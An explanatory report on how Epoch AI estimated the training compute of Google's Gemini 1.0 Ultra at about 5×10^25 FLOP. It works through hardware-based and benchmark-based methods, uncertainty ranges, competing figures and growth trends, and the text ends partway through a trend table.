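# Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra

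## What Google disclosed and what Epoch had to estimate

Gemini 1.0 Ultra is a large AI model that Google announced on 6 December 2023. It was the most capable of three sizes, above Pro and Nano, and could take in text, images, audio and video. Google has never published how much computation it used to train the model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates the total at about 5×10^25 operations. Google's technical report on Gemini covers the engineering of the training run at length but includes almost no information about its size.

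### Training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations done per second.

Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, according to *Estimation*, the methods section of its documentation. It includes pretraining in its training compute totals and records later fine-tuning in a separate column. Epoch does not adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

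For scale, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch's outside estimate for GPT-4, released less than three years later in March 2023, is about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, or seventy times as much. At 5×10^25 FLOP, also an outside estimate, Ultra would have used nearly two and a half times the compute of GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put the monthly capacity of the largest site, which has newer hardware, at more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's, or about eight the size of Ultra's.

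People track training compute mainly because it correlates with capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats it as a useful proxy, since benchmark scores tend to rise with it. Lawmakers have also used it as a proxy to decide which models get extra rules.

The number is also useful to forecasters. In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026), with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, divides the causes of AI progress into compute and know-how. More compute needs chip factories, grid connections and power plants, which can take years to build, while better training methods face no such physical limit. So it matters which of the two has contributed more to progress, and nobody can tell without compute figures for the leading models.

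Ultra solved 32% of a set of American competition mathematics problems, compared with 30% for GPT-4. That is a rather modest improvement if Ultra used more than twice GPT-4's training compute, but Google's methods look better if the two runs were about the same size. Which of these is true can't be determined from the test scores alone.

### Epoch's database

Epoch AI publishes its estimates in a database it first assembled for the report *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs only to be reliably documented, include a component that learns, and have been trained rather than just described in theory. On 13 June 2026 the database held 3,545 models.

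A smaller group carries the label "notable", and any one of several things will earn it:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is the larger sum
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark
- comparable historical significance, or a judgment by Epoch's staff that the model matters as much as the others

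Google claimed the best result to date for Ultra on 30 of the 32 benchmarks it reported, so Ultra qualifies on performance alone.

None of these criteria requires a known compute figure. When a developer publishes a total, Epoch enters it. Otherwise the staff prefer to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data. If they can't, they estimate compute from the hardware, or from the model's test scores when hardware details are also scarce. For many models they enter no value. Of roughly 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 had one when Epoch's researchers made their 2025 projections.

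Developers rarely report training compute for the largest models. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and its list cites a total reported directly by the developer for only one, Inflection-2. The other entries are based on counts, hardware calculations or inferences from benchmarks, and some give no number. Ultra's entry is unusual mostly because it stayed at the top for so long.

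### What Google's report contains

Google's Gemini Team trained Ultra on TPU v4, a processor that Google designs for AI work, according to the team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023). The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the chip's peak speed as 275×10^12 FLOP/s. Google installs these chips in pods of 4,096, each with an optical switch that can rewire blocks of 64 chips into new layouts in about ten seconds. For Ultra, the engineers kept a few blocks in each pod as spares.

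The training run was too big for one site. Google describes "a large fleet" of chips across multiple data centers, with the pods connected over its own network. Each pod split the model among its chips, while different pods worked on different portions of the data. There must therefore have been at least two pods, or about 8,000 chips excluding spares, but this description gives no upper limit.

Google also reports a measure of reliability it calls "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps. For its largest training job, goodput rose from 85% to 97%, mostly because the engineers kept spare copies of the model's state in memory and could restart from those after a failure. Goodput is easy to confuse with utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, but a compute estimate needs both. A cluster can spend 97% of its time on useful steps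 and still run at well under half its peak speed during them. Google gives no utilization figure for Ultra, but Epoch puts typical utilization for large runs at 30–50%.

Google gave only hints about how long Ultra's training run took. Pretraining for the smaller Pro model took "a matter of weeks" on a fraction of Ultra's resources. The team also expected silent data corruption, where faulty hardware produces wrong results without raising an error, to affect training every week or two. Both remarks are consistent with a run of one month or several.

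Google does not state Ultra's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the number of tokens it trained on (small pieces of text or other data), the number of chips used, the length of training, or the total compute. This was a choice about the larger models, because its Gemini report gives exact parameter counts for the two versions of Nano, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion. In Ultra's model card, the standardized summary at the back of the report, the lines for compute requirements and model statistics both read "Not reported".

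### Why the usual count fails

With parameters and tokens in hand, anyone can work out training compute in one line. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice that. Together they come to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

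Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The count of training tokens includes repeated passes through the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the parameter count includes only those active for each token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, shows how well this works when the developer is open. Meta disclosed 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. So:

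6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper also states the total, and it matches. There is very little left to argue about.

Google disclosed neither Ultra's parameter count nor the number of tokens it was trained on. But the Gemini Team writes that it chose the number of tokens for its largest models by following Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers who worked out in 2022 how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. The rule of thumb usually taken from that work is about 20 tokens per parameter. If Ultra followed this rule and has N parameters, it was trained on about 20N tokens, and the formula for training compute becomes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N².

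A fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters is consistent with a wide range of compute totals. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 300-billion-parameter Ultra would have needed about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and a trillion-parameter one about 1.2×10^26. Epoch's estimate of 5×10^25 would correspond to roughly 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which is plausible, but so are many other combinations.

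The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also uncertain here, because Google cites the approach without giving the ratio it arrived at, and Ultra's training data included images, audio and video. Another developer's ratio can't be assumed to apply either, since developers use different ones. Meta, for example, used about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B. Google describes Ultra's architecture only as a Transformer decoder with improvements, so even a leaked parameter count would not show how many parameters were active for each token.

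### The entry, and its time at the top

A 2025 copy of Epoch's public table *Compute-intensive models* has entries for both models. Here is what each developer disclosed and what Epoch filled in for Ultra.

| | Llama 3.1 405B, disclosed | Ultra, disclosed | Ultra, Epoch's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | no | blank |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | no | blank |
| Chip | Nvidia H100 | TPU v4 | TPU v4 |
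| Number of chips | 16,384 | "a large fleet" | 57,000 |
| Training compute | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | no | 5×10^25 FLOP |

In its note on the compute figure, Epoch describes it as an estimate based on "limited evidence". Epoch reached it by comparing Ultra's benchmark results with those of other models and making "guesstimates about the hardware setup". Epoch labels the estimate "Speculative", the lowest of its three grades of confidence.

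Epoch uses firmer wording in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, where it describes the same figure as drawing on "known hardware details". The chip type and pod size are known, but Google never confirmed the figure of 57,000 chips, which looks like fourteen full pods (57,344 chips) rounded down.

Estimates tend to lose caveats like these when they are repeated. The paper *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) states that Gemini was trained on 57,000 TPU v4 chips for 136,800,000 chip-hours, without indicating that the chip count is an estimate. The chip-hours figure is equal to 57,000 chips running 24 hours a day for 100 days.

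On Epoch's current figures, Ultra was the largest entry by training compute for a little over fourteen months, from its announcement on 6 December 2023, when it displaced GPT-4, until 17 February 2025. The next largest entries in that period were GPT-4o in May 2024 and Llama 3.1 405B in July, both at about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Ultra's figure was about a third higher than Llama's, but only Llama's was firm, and a modest error in Ultra's would have been enough to change the order.

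The ranking also included only models with a compute estimate. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) named GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as the largest models in the database. It added in a footnote that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 were probably among the largest models yet trained, though Epoch had no compute figures for them. Epoch later used test scores to estimate that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus each took about 1.6×10^25 FLOP to train, which would rank both below Ultra.

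Epoch estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with 4.6×10^26 FLOP, about nine times its estimate for Ultra. It based this on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on xAI's own comparisons with its earlier model. Grok-3 was the first model in the dataset above 10^26 FLOP.

As of autumn 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though larger ones may well exist. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that almost none of the leading models of the past year have even a crude estimate. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a statement from Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the pretraining stage. Google has disclosed less than this about Ultra's training compute.

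## Making the estimate from chips and from test scores

Without parameter or token counts, Epoch AI had to estimate Ultra's training compute indirectly. It calculated how many operations Google's chips could have done during a plausible training run. It also compared Ultra's test scores with those of other models, and combined the two results into one figure.

### The hardware estimate

If you know how fast the chips worked and for how long, you know how many operations they did. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula:

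Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

When a developer discloses the chips and the time, there isn't much left to guess. OpenAI wrote that its 2020 image generator ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or 250 of them for ten. Epoch AI uses this as its worked example. A V100 has a peak speed of 125×10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which Epoch assumes OpenAI used, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 30%:

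2,500 × 86,400 × (125×10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

Google disclosed that it trained Ultra on TPU v4 chips, which have a peak speed of 275×10^12 FLOP/s each. On many chips the peak depends heavily on the number format, but Google lists the same TPU v4 peak for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, so the choice between those two doesn't affect the estimate. The number of chips, the utilization and the training time have to come from press reports, comparisons with other models or guesswork.

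**Number of chips.** In 2024, a forum reader found two chip counts in Epoch's notebook, a document of text and runnable code that contains its calculation. Epoch attributed the lower count to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, which thought Google could have trained Ultra on "7+7" pods. That presumably means seven pods at each of two sites, and fourteen pods would account for the 57,000 chips in Epoch's database. The higher count is from the technology news site The Information, which reported that Google had amassed 77,000 TPU v4 chips for Gemini.

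These counts may not conflict. The Information was describing the chips for the whole Gemini effort, which could include the smaller models and many experiments, whereas SemiAnalysis was describing the run for Ultra. If so, 57,000 is the better number for Ultra. Google keeps spare chips in each pod, which would lower the number slightly, since each block of 64 spares is 1.6% of a pod.

**Utilization.** No large training run gets close to the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI says this is partly because processors wait for data from memory, chips wait for data from other chips, and the work doesn't always divide evenly among them. It cites a utilization of about 25% for GPT-3. A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximize utilization got 43–52%, and Google reached 56.5% with LaMDA, one of its earlier language models. Google may have been better at this than most, but Ultra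 was a much larger run, spread over several data centers. A utilization of 40% is a reasonable middle value to calculate with.

**Time.** An average month has about 2.63×10^6 seconds. In one month at 40% utilization, 57,000 chips would do:

57,000 × (275×10^12) × 0.4 × (2.63×10^6) ≈ 1.6×10^25 FLOP

With 77,000 chips the result is about 2.2×10^25. To reach Epoch's figure of 5×10^25, Google would therefore have needed about 3.0 months on the smaller cluster, or 2.2 months on the larger one. Other durations give quite different totals:

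| Training time at 40% utilization | 57,000 chips | 77,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.3×10^25 FLOP | 4.5×10^25 FLOP |
| 3 months | 4.9×10^25 FLOP | 6.7×10^25 FLOP |
| 4 months | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 8.9×10^25 FLOP |
| 6 months | 9.9×10^25 FLOP | 1.3×10^26 FLOP |

There is little outside commentary on the training duration, and it doesn't settle much. In May 2023, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told AIwire (2023) that training would take "likely a couple of months", which he described as extrapolation and speculation. With either chip count, two months of training would put Ultra's compute a little below Epoch's estimate.

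Three months later, Patel and Nishball (2023) predicted in SemiAnalysis's *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google was on pace to reach five times GPT-4's pretraining compute before the end of the year. Using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be about 1.05×10^26 FLOP, twice what Epoch now lists for Ultra. At 40% utilization, a run of that size would take more than six months on 57,000 chips, or nearly five on 77,000. The prediction was made before Google released the model, so it should carry little weight against an estimate made afterwards.

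According to the forum reader, the notebook's hardware calculation gave about 6×10^25 FLOP, using ranges for duration and utilization that the reader disputed. At 40% utilization, that much compute would take 3.6 months on 57,000 chips or 2.7 months on 77,000.

### Comparing Ultra's hardware with other runs

Epoch AI's tables now list 100 days of training for Ultra alongside the 5×10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, 57,000 chips would do about 1.35×10^26 operations in 100 days, so Epoch's figures imply a utilization of 37%.

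The same calculation works for two models whose developers disclosed the numbers of parameters and tokens, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Both developers used Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989×10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | Nemotron-4 340B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 57,000 TPU v4 | 16,384 H100 | 6,144 H100 |
| Combined peak speed | 1.57×10^19 FLOP/s | 1.62×10^19 FLOP/s | 6.1×10^18 FLOP/s |
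| Training time in Epoch's table | 100 days | 89 days | 92 days |
| Training compute | 5.0×10^25 FLOP | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 1.8×10^25 FLOP |
| Implied utilization | 37% | 30% | 37% |

Ultra's 57,000 TPU v4 chips had almost the same combined speed as Llama's 16,384 H100s, because an H100 is about 3.6 times as fast as a TPU v4. Epoch's higher total for Ultra therefore depends on a slightly longer run and higher utilization.

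Nemotron is a useful check on the hardware method. In *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch calculates its compute as 1.8×10^25 FLOP from 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, and notes that a hardware estimate is also possible because Nvidia reported a utilization of 41–42%. With that utilization, all 6,144 chips and 92 days, the hardware formula gives about 2.0×10^25 FLOP. This is about 10% too high, probably because Nvidia used *up to* 6,144 chips and not always all of them, and because the 92 days include any interruptions. The formula is therefore fairly accurate when its inputs are good, but most of the inputs for Ultra are not.

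The 37% utilization shows only that Epoch's entries are consistent with each other. It doesn't confirm Ultra's figure, because Google never published a training time and the 100 days is also an estimate. The entries fit the higher chip count less well. If Google had used 77,000 chips for 100 days, a total of 5×10^25 would imply a utilization of only 27%, a bit below the normal range for large runs. At 40% utilization, the total would be about 7.3×10^25.

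### Benchmark imputation

Benchmark imputation means inferring a model's training compute from its test scores. It relies on the tendency of scores to rise with compute and needs no information about hardware. This relationship is fairly predictable within one family of models but less so across developers, because their data and training methods differ.

Epoch AI has published a procedure for language models:

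1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, such as MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions), both for models with known compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against training compute, using the models with known compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

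The curve is a sigmoid, which is shaped like a stretched S. It is nearly flat at the bottom, where models are too weak to get many questions right, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again as scores approach the maximum. Compute goes on a logarithmic scale, so each step along the axis multiplies it by a fixed amount. In its simplest form, for a test on which scores run from 0 to 1, the curve is:

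score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k determines how steep the curve is. Fitting the curve means choosing the k and m that best match the known models. To go from a score to compute, you turn the formula round:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The fraction at the end is the odds of a right answer, so a model that scores 75% has odds of 3 to 1. Using a sigmoid curve means assuming that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies these odds by the same factor, so small examples are easy to work out by hand.

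As an example with invented numbers, suppose two models are known to have been trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and a third model's training compute is undisclosed. All three have scores on the same three tests.

| Invented test | Score at 10^24 FLOP | Score at 10^25 FLOP | Unknown model's score | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 84% | 3.2×10^25 FLOP |
| B | 20% | 50% | 60% | 2.0×10^25 FLOP |
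| C | 50% | 67% | 82% | 1.5×10^26 FLOP |

On test A, the odds triple from 1 to 3 with a tenfold increase in compute. The unknown model's odds are 84 to 16, or 5.25. Going from 1 to 5.25 takes about 1.51 triplings (ln 5.25 / ln 3 ≈ 1.51), so the model's compute is about 10^(24 + 1.51), or 3.2×10^25 FLOP. The other two rows work the same way. The estimate would be the median of the three results, 3.2×10^25 FLOP.

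Test C shows why Epoch uses the median. Its curve is shallow, so small differences in score turn into large differences in compute. A score of 80% would have implied 1.0×10^26 FLOP, and two more percentage points would have added another 50%. The mean of the three results is 6.9×10^25, more than twice the median, and almost all of the difference is due to this test. A real fit would use more than two known models per benchmark, and the curve would pass near the points instead of exactly through them. Epoch checks its fits by leaving out models with known compute and estimating that compute, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of about two.

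The choice of known models also matters. Training methods improve, so a recent model can match an older one's scores with less compute, and a curve fitted to old, inefficient models overestimates a new model's compute. Epoch therefore uses only models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, which came out in 2024.

That filter, at least in its published form, can't have been part of the original estimate for Ultra. Epoch AI had already given the figure of 5×10^25 FLOP in a May 2024 analysis of compute trends, and the published procedure relies on later models, including Llama 3.1 405B from July. So Epoch must have compared Ultra's scores with those of other models by an earlier method, which may have been much simpler.

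Running the published procedure on Ultra today would probably give too low a figure. The curve would show how much compute an efficient 2024 model needed to get the same scores, and Google may well have needed more to train Ultra with its 2023 methods. Epoch AI avoided the opposite error when it declined to impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model was newer than the others and the result would probably have been too high.

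Ultra's own scores can give a rough estimate of its compute. On competition mathematics problems, Ultra got 32% and GPT-4 got 30%, so Ultra's odds of a right answer were about 10% better. If a tenfold increase in compute tripled the odds on this test (an invented slope, as in test A), this difference would correspond to about 1.2 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.6×10^25 FLOP. If it only doubled the odds, the difference would correspond to about 1.4 times GPT-4's compute. This is only one test out of many, but it shows how test scores could imply a lower estimate than the hardware does.

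### Combining the two

Epoch AI does not state how much weight it gives each kind of evidence, either in its entries for Ultra or in its documentation. It only recommends combining test scores with whatever else is known about a developer's computing resources.

Combining the two estimates is useful because they mostly go wrong in different ways. A false rumor about the number of chips would distort only the estimate made from chips, and an unusually efficient training method would distort only the one made from test scores. If the two estimates agree, that is better evidence than either alone.

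According to the forum reader, the hardware estimate was about 6×10^25 FLOP. The published figure is 5×10^25, so the estimate from Ultra's test scores was presumably lower. How much lower depends on how the two were weighted. If Epoch took a geometric mean, a sensible way to average estimates that could be off by some factor in either direction, equal weights would imply a benchmark estimate of about 4.2×10^25. The benchmark estimate would have been about 3.5×10^25 if the hardware estimate had double weight, and 4.6×10^25 if the benchmark estimate did.

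This is only an inference, and the difference between 5 and 6 is small enough that rounding could explain a fair amount of it. Epoch may also have looked at both results and chosen a round number.

Epoch AI warns against using compute figures derived from benchmarks to analyze how benchmark scores depend on compute, because those figures were calculated from an assumed relationship between the two. Ultra's figure derives only partly from benchmarks, but the warning still applies. Someone who wants to know whether Google used its compute efficiently can't just divide Ultra's scores by 5×10^25 FLOP, because if Ultra had scored worse, Epoch's estimate of its compute would presumably have been lower as well. The hardware figure of 6×10^25 FLOP would be better for that question, although it is shaky.

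## Judging how far off the estimate could be

### Epoch's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence label, and in the 2025 copy Ultra's is "Speculative". Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page built on Epoch's data as of November 2026, reproduces the current definitions:

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | a developer's paper gives the technical details |
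| Likely | within 10 times | same method, but weaker inputs, such as a detailed leak |
| Speculative | within 31 times | a best guess, for example from models with similar capabilities |

Epoch AI rounds the last factor to 30 on its data page. It also puts a question mark beside Speculative models on its graphs to warn readers that the numbers aren't very precise. Each label describes the least certain of a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring blanks. Ultra has no entry for parameter count or dataset size, so its label must describe its training compute.

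Taken literally, the label means Ultra's training compute was anywhere from 1.6×10^24 to 1.6×10^27 FLOP. Neither end is believable. At 40% utilization, 57,000 chips would reach the lower figure in about three days, but Google has said that even the smaller Pro model took weeks. The upper figure would take 77,000 chips more than two years at peak speed, or nearly six years at 40% utilization, and the TPU v4 only came out in 2021.

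Epoch AI also labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", but unlike for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it calculated an interval. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% range of 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP around the estimate of 2.1×10^25. That is a factor of 2.6 down and 2.1 up, which would be narrow enough for "Confident" if only the width mattered. Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate because the hardware and training time came from secondhand reports. The label is therefore a better guide to the quality of the evidence than to the size of the error.

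The labels originally had no numbers. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defined "Speculative" as an estimate made "using multiple assumptions which could be wrong". If Epoch chose Ultra's label when it first added the model, it used this definition and attached the factor of 31 later.

Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels Ultra's figure "Low-precision" but doesn't define the term. It must mean something different from "Speculative", a separate label that Epoch uses in the same list, mostly for models with no figure, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also labeled "Low-precision", and Epoch puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, a factor of three either side of its estimate. Epoch probably thinks its figure for Ultra could be off by a factor closer to two or three than to 31.

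### Chips, utilization and time

Of the three unknowns in the hardware formula, the number of chips probably adds the least uncertainty, because the two secondhand counts, 57,000 and 77,000, differ by a factor of only 1.35.

Utilization is a bit less certain. The forum reader who went through Epoch's notebook said the calculation assumed 40–60% and thought that was too high. Epoch's documentation supports the reader, giving 30–50% as typical for large runs. The top of the notebook's range isn't absurd, since Google reached 56.5% with the much smaller LaMDA. An estimate can still count as "Confident" when only utilization is missing, because the gap between 30% and 50% is small enough.

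Downtime could lower the total further. If a utilization figure covers only the time the chips spent on useful training, the result has to be multiplied by goodput, the share of total time spent that way. According to *Gemini*, Google had raised goodput on its largest job to 97%, so this correction is probably only about 3%.

The training time is the biggest problem with the estimate. A reader of the notebook found that its text gives a range of three to six months, but its code uses one to six months. They concluded that one of these was a bug, and calculated that using three to six months in the code would raise the hardware estimate from 6×10^25 to about 10^26 FLOP.

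These numbers can be checked roughly without the notebook. Taking the geometric mean of each range (the square root of the low value times the high value) gives about 66,000 chips, 49% utilization and 2.45 months, so:

66,000 × (275×10^12) × 0.49 × 2.45 × (2.63×10^6) ≈ 5.7×10^25 FLOP

This is close to the notebook's result. With a range of three to six months, the geometric mean is 4.24 months and the total becomes 9.9×10^25 FLOP, which matches the reader's figure.

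Replacing 40–60% utilization with 30–50% lowers the two results to 4.5×10^25 and 7.8×10^25, so the reader's two criticisms partly offset each other. If both are right, the hardware estimate should go up by about 30%. The published figure should go up by less because it also depends on test scores.

It isn't obvious which range of training times is better. Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B each took about three months, but *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of only about 33 days for the models in its dataset with known training times. Most of those models were far smaller than Ultra, so one month seems unlikely, but ruling out two months would take real evidence.

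Here are the totals for several training times, with each cell running from 30% to 50% utilization:

| Training time | 57,000 chips (10^25 FLOP) | 77,000 chips (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5–4.1 | 3.3–5.6 |
| 3 months | 3.7–6.2 | 5.0–8.4 |
| 4 months | 4.9–8.2 | 6.7–11.1 |
| 6 months | 7.4–12.4 | 10.0–16.7 |

The highest total is nearly seven times the lowest, and training time alone accounts for a factor of three. Epoch's 5×10^25 is toward the low end of the range. A much lower total requires a run of two or three months, and usually the smaller chip count or low utilization as well.

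The corners of the table are unlikely because they require every input to be at its extreme at once. One way to allow for this is to treat each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and assume the errors are independent. With one to six months and 30–50% utilization, the hardware estimate is 4.5×10^25 within a factor of 2.6, or about 1.8×10^25 to 1.2×10^26. With three to six months, it is 7.8×10^25 within a factor of 1.6, or about 5.0×10^25 to 1.2×10^26. Epoch's published figure is at the bottom of this second interval, so it matters quite a lot whether the mistake was in the notebook's text or in its code.

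These intervals assume that the reported chip counts are roughly right. If both reports were badly wrong, the true training compute could be well outside the intervals.

Cottier and colleagues use a similar margin in their study of training costs, where they treat chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) as accurate within a factor of three. They apply this margin to all their models, and Ultra is harder to estimate than most. Their estimate of Ultra's hardware and energy cost, about $30 million, is even less certain because Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they had to estimate the price of the chips too. They consider such costs accurate only within a factor of five.

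With errors this large, even Ultra's rank is uncertain. Suppose Ultra's true compute is within a factor of 2.6 of 5×10^25, GPT-4's is within a factor of 2.3 of 2.1×10^25, and the errors are again independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Then there is about an 87% chance that Ultra used more compute than GPT-4, but only about a 68% chance that it used more than Llama 3.1 405B, whose total is known.

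### How well test scores predict compute

When Epoch AI tested benchmark imputation on left-out models, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Three of the results show how much the accuracy varied:

| Model left out | True compute | Estimate from scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 (Alibaba) | 3.0×10^24 FLOP | 3.4×10^24 FLOP | 1.1 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | 1.0×10^24 FLOP | 4.6×10^24 FLOP | 4.6 times too high |
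| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 2.6×10^25 FLOP | too low by a factor of 1.5 |

The Llama result is the most relevant to Ultra because the two models are probably similar in scale. In a separate test, Epoch left out the whole Llama 3 family, and its estimate for the 405B model rose to 4.6×10^25. That is 1.8 times the previous estimate, and the only change was the set of models used to fit the curve.

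Epoch lists only seven results, none for a model larger than Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison was probably harder for Ultra. When Google announced it, the largest developer-reported total on Epoch's list was 1.0×10^25 FLOP, for Inflection-2. To reach about 5×10^25 FLOP, Epoch would have had to either extend a curve well past the last reported total or rely on its own estimate for GPT-4, in which case any error in that estimate would have carried over to Ultra's.

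Better algorithms add a further bias. If a developer needs only 1/g of the compute that the reference models would need to reach a score, imputation overestimates its compute by a factor of g. For example, if Ultra's training methods had been twice as efficient as those of the reference models, and it had been trained with 2.5×10^25 FLOP, the estimate would have been 5×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2's result is what you would expect from a model that was unusually efficient for its size, but one model isn't enough to establish that this was the cause.

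This bias would have made the original benchmark estimate for Ultra too high if Epoch compared Ultra mainly with older models. But Google trained Ultra on images, audio and video as well as text, which could have made the estimate too low, because the compute used on those may do little to raise scores on text-based tests. It's hard to tell from outside Google which effect was larger.

If Epoch weighted the benchmark and hardware estimates equally, the benchmark estimate would have been around 4.2×10^25, and an average-sized error would put the true value between about 1.9×10^25 and 9.2×10^25. That range is too wide to tell whether three months of training is more likely than five.

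### Earlier and rival figures

Other published or reported figures are all higher than Epoch's current one.

| Figure from | Date | Ultra's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, forecast before release | August 2023 | about 10.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, as reported on Metaculus | February 2024 | about 9×10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, current figure | by May 2024 | 5×10^25 FLOP |
| SemiAnalysis, chart | June 2024 | about 7×10^25 FLOP |
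| Forum reader | 2024 | about 8×10^25 FLOP |

SemiAnalysis's pre-release forecast deserves the least weight. In the same article, the firm also saw a clear path to 20 times GPT-4's compute a year later. Its June 2024 figure is more useful, but the forum reader estimated it from a dot on a chart. The same chart put Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had not yet released, at about 5×10^25 FLOP. Meta later disclosed 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so SemiAnalysis was about 30% too high on the only model that can be checked.

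The reader's estimate depends on the others. The reader took SemiAnalysis's figures of 7×10^25 and 57,000 chips and inferred a run of about four months. Four months on 77,000 chips would give roughly 9×10^25, and the reader settled on 8×10^25. Epoch used the same chip counts but a shorter training time. The agreement between 7×10^25 and 8×10^25 therefore adds less support for a higher figure than agreement between independent estimates would.

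The evidence for Epoch's earlier figure is secondhand. The forum reader remembered seeing either 8×10^25 or 10^26. The reader also found a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose background text attributed a figure of 9×10^25 to Epoch in February 2024. Epoch's analysis of compute trends that May used 5×10^25. If the Metaculus text was right, Epoch cut its estimate by nearly half within about three months. The analysis gives no reason for a change, and Epoch's database note on Ultra doesn't mention an earlier figure.

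The notebook's inconsistent training times may explain the drop from 9×10^25 to 5×10^25, a factor of 1.8. Widening the range from 3–6 months to 1–6 months lowers the hardware estimate by a factor of 1.7. Epoch may have widened the range on purpose and forgotten to update the text, in which case the code is right. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit perfectly. If the earlier figure already relied heavily on test scores, changing the training time alone would have lowered it by less.

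Epoch doesn't address the criticism in its note on Ultra or in its documentation. Perhaps nobody reported it to Epoch, since the reader posted it on a forum and the Epoch AI guide asks people to report errors by email or by commenting on the entry. The guide has a "Wrong" label for entries with known mistakes, but Ultra was still labeled "Speculative" in the 2025 copy, and Epoch's more recent list of models above 10^25 FLOP still gives 5.0×10^25 for Ultra.

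## Using the estimate in compute trends and threshold forecasts

### The growth trend

In May 2024, Epoch AI concluded that the compute used to train notable models had been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 per year. It then checked whether this trend would have predicted values already observed (a retrodiction). It started from GPT-3, which was released in late May 2020 and trained with about 3×10^23 FLOP, and multiplied that figure by 4 or 5 for each year after the release.

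| | Epoch's estimate | At 4 times a year | At 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2×10^25 FLOP | 1×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| Ultra, December 2023 | 5×10^25 FLOP | 4×10^25 FLOP | 8×10^25 FLOP |

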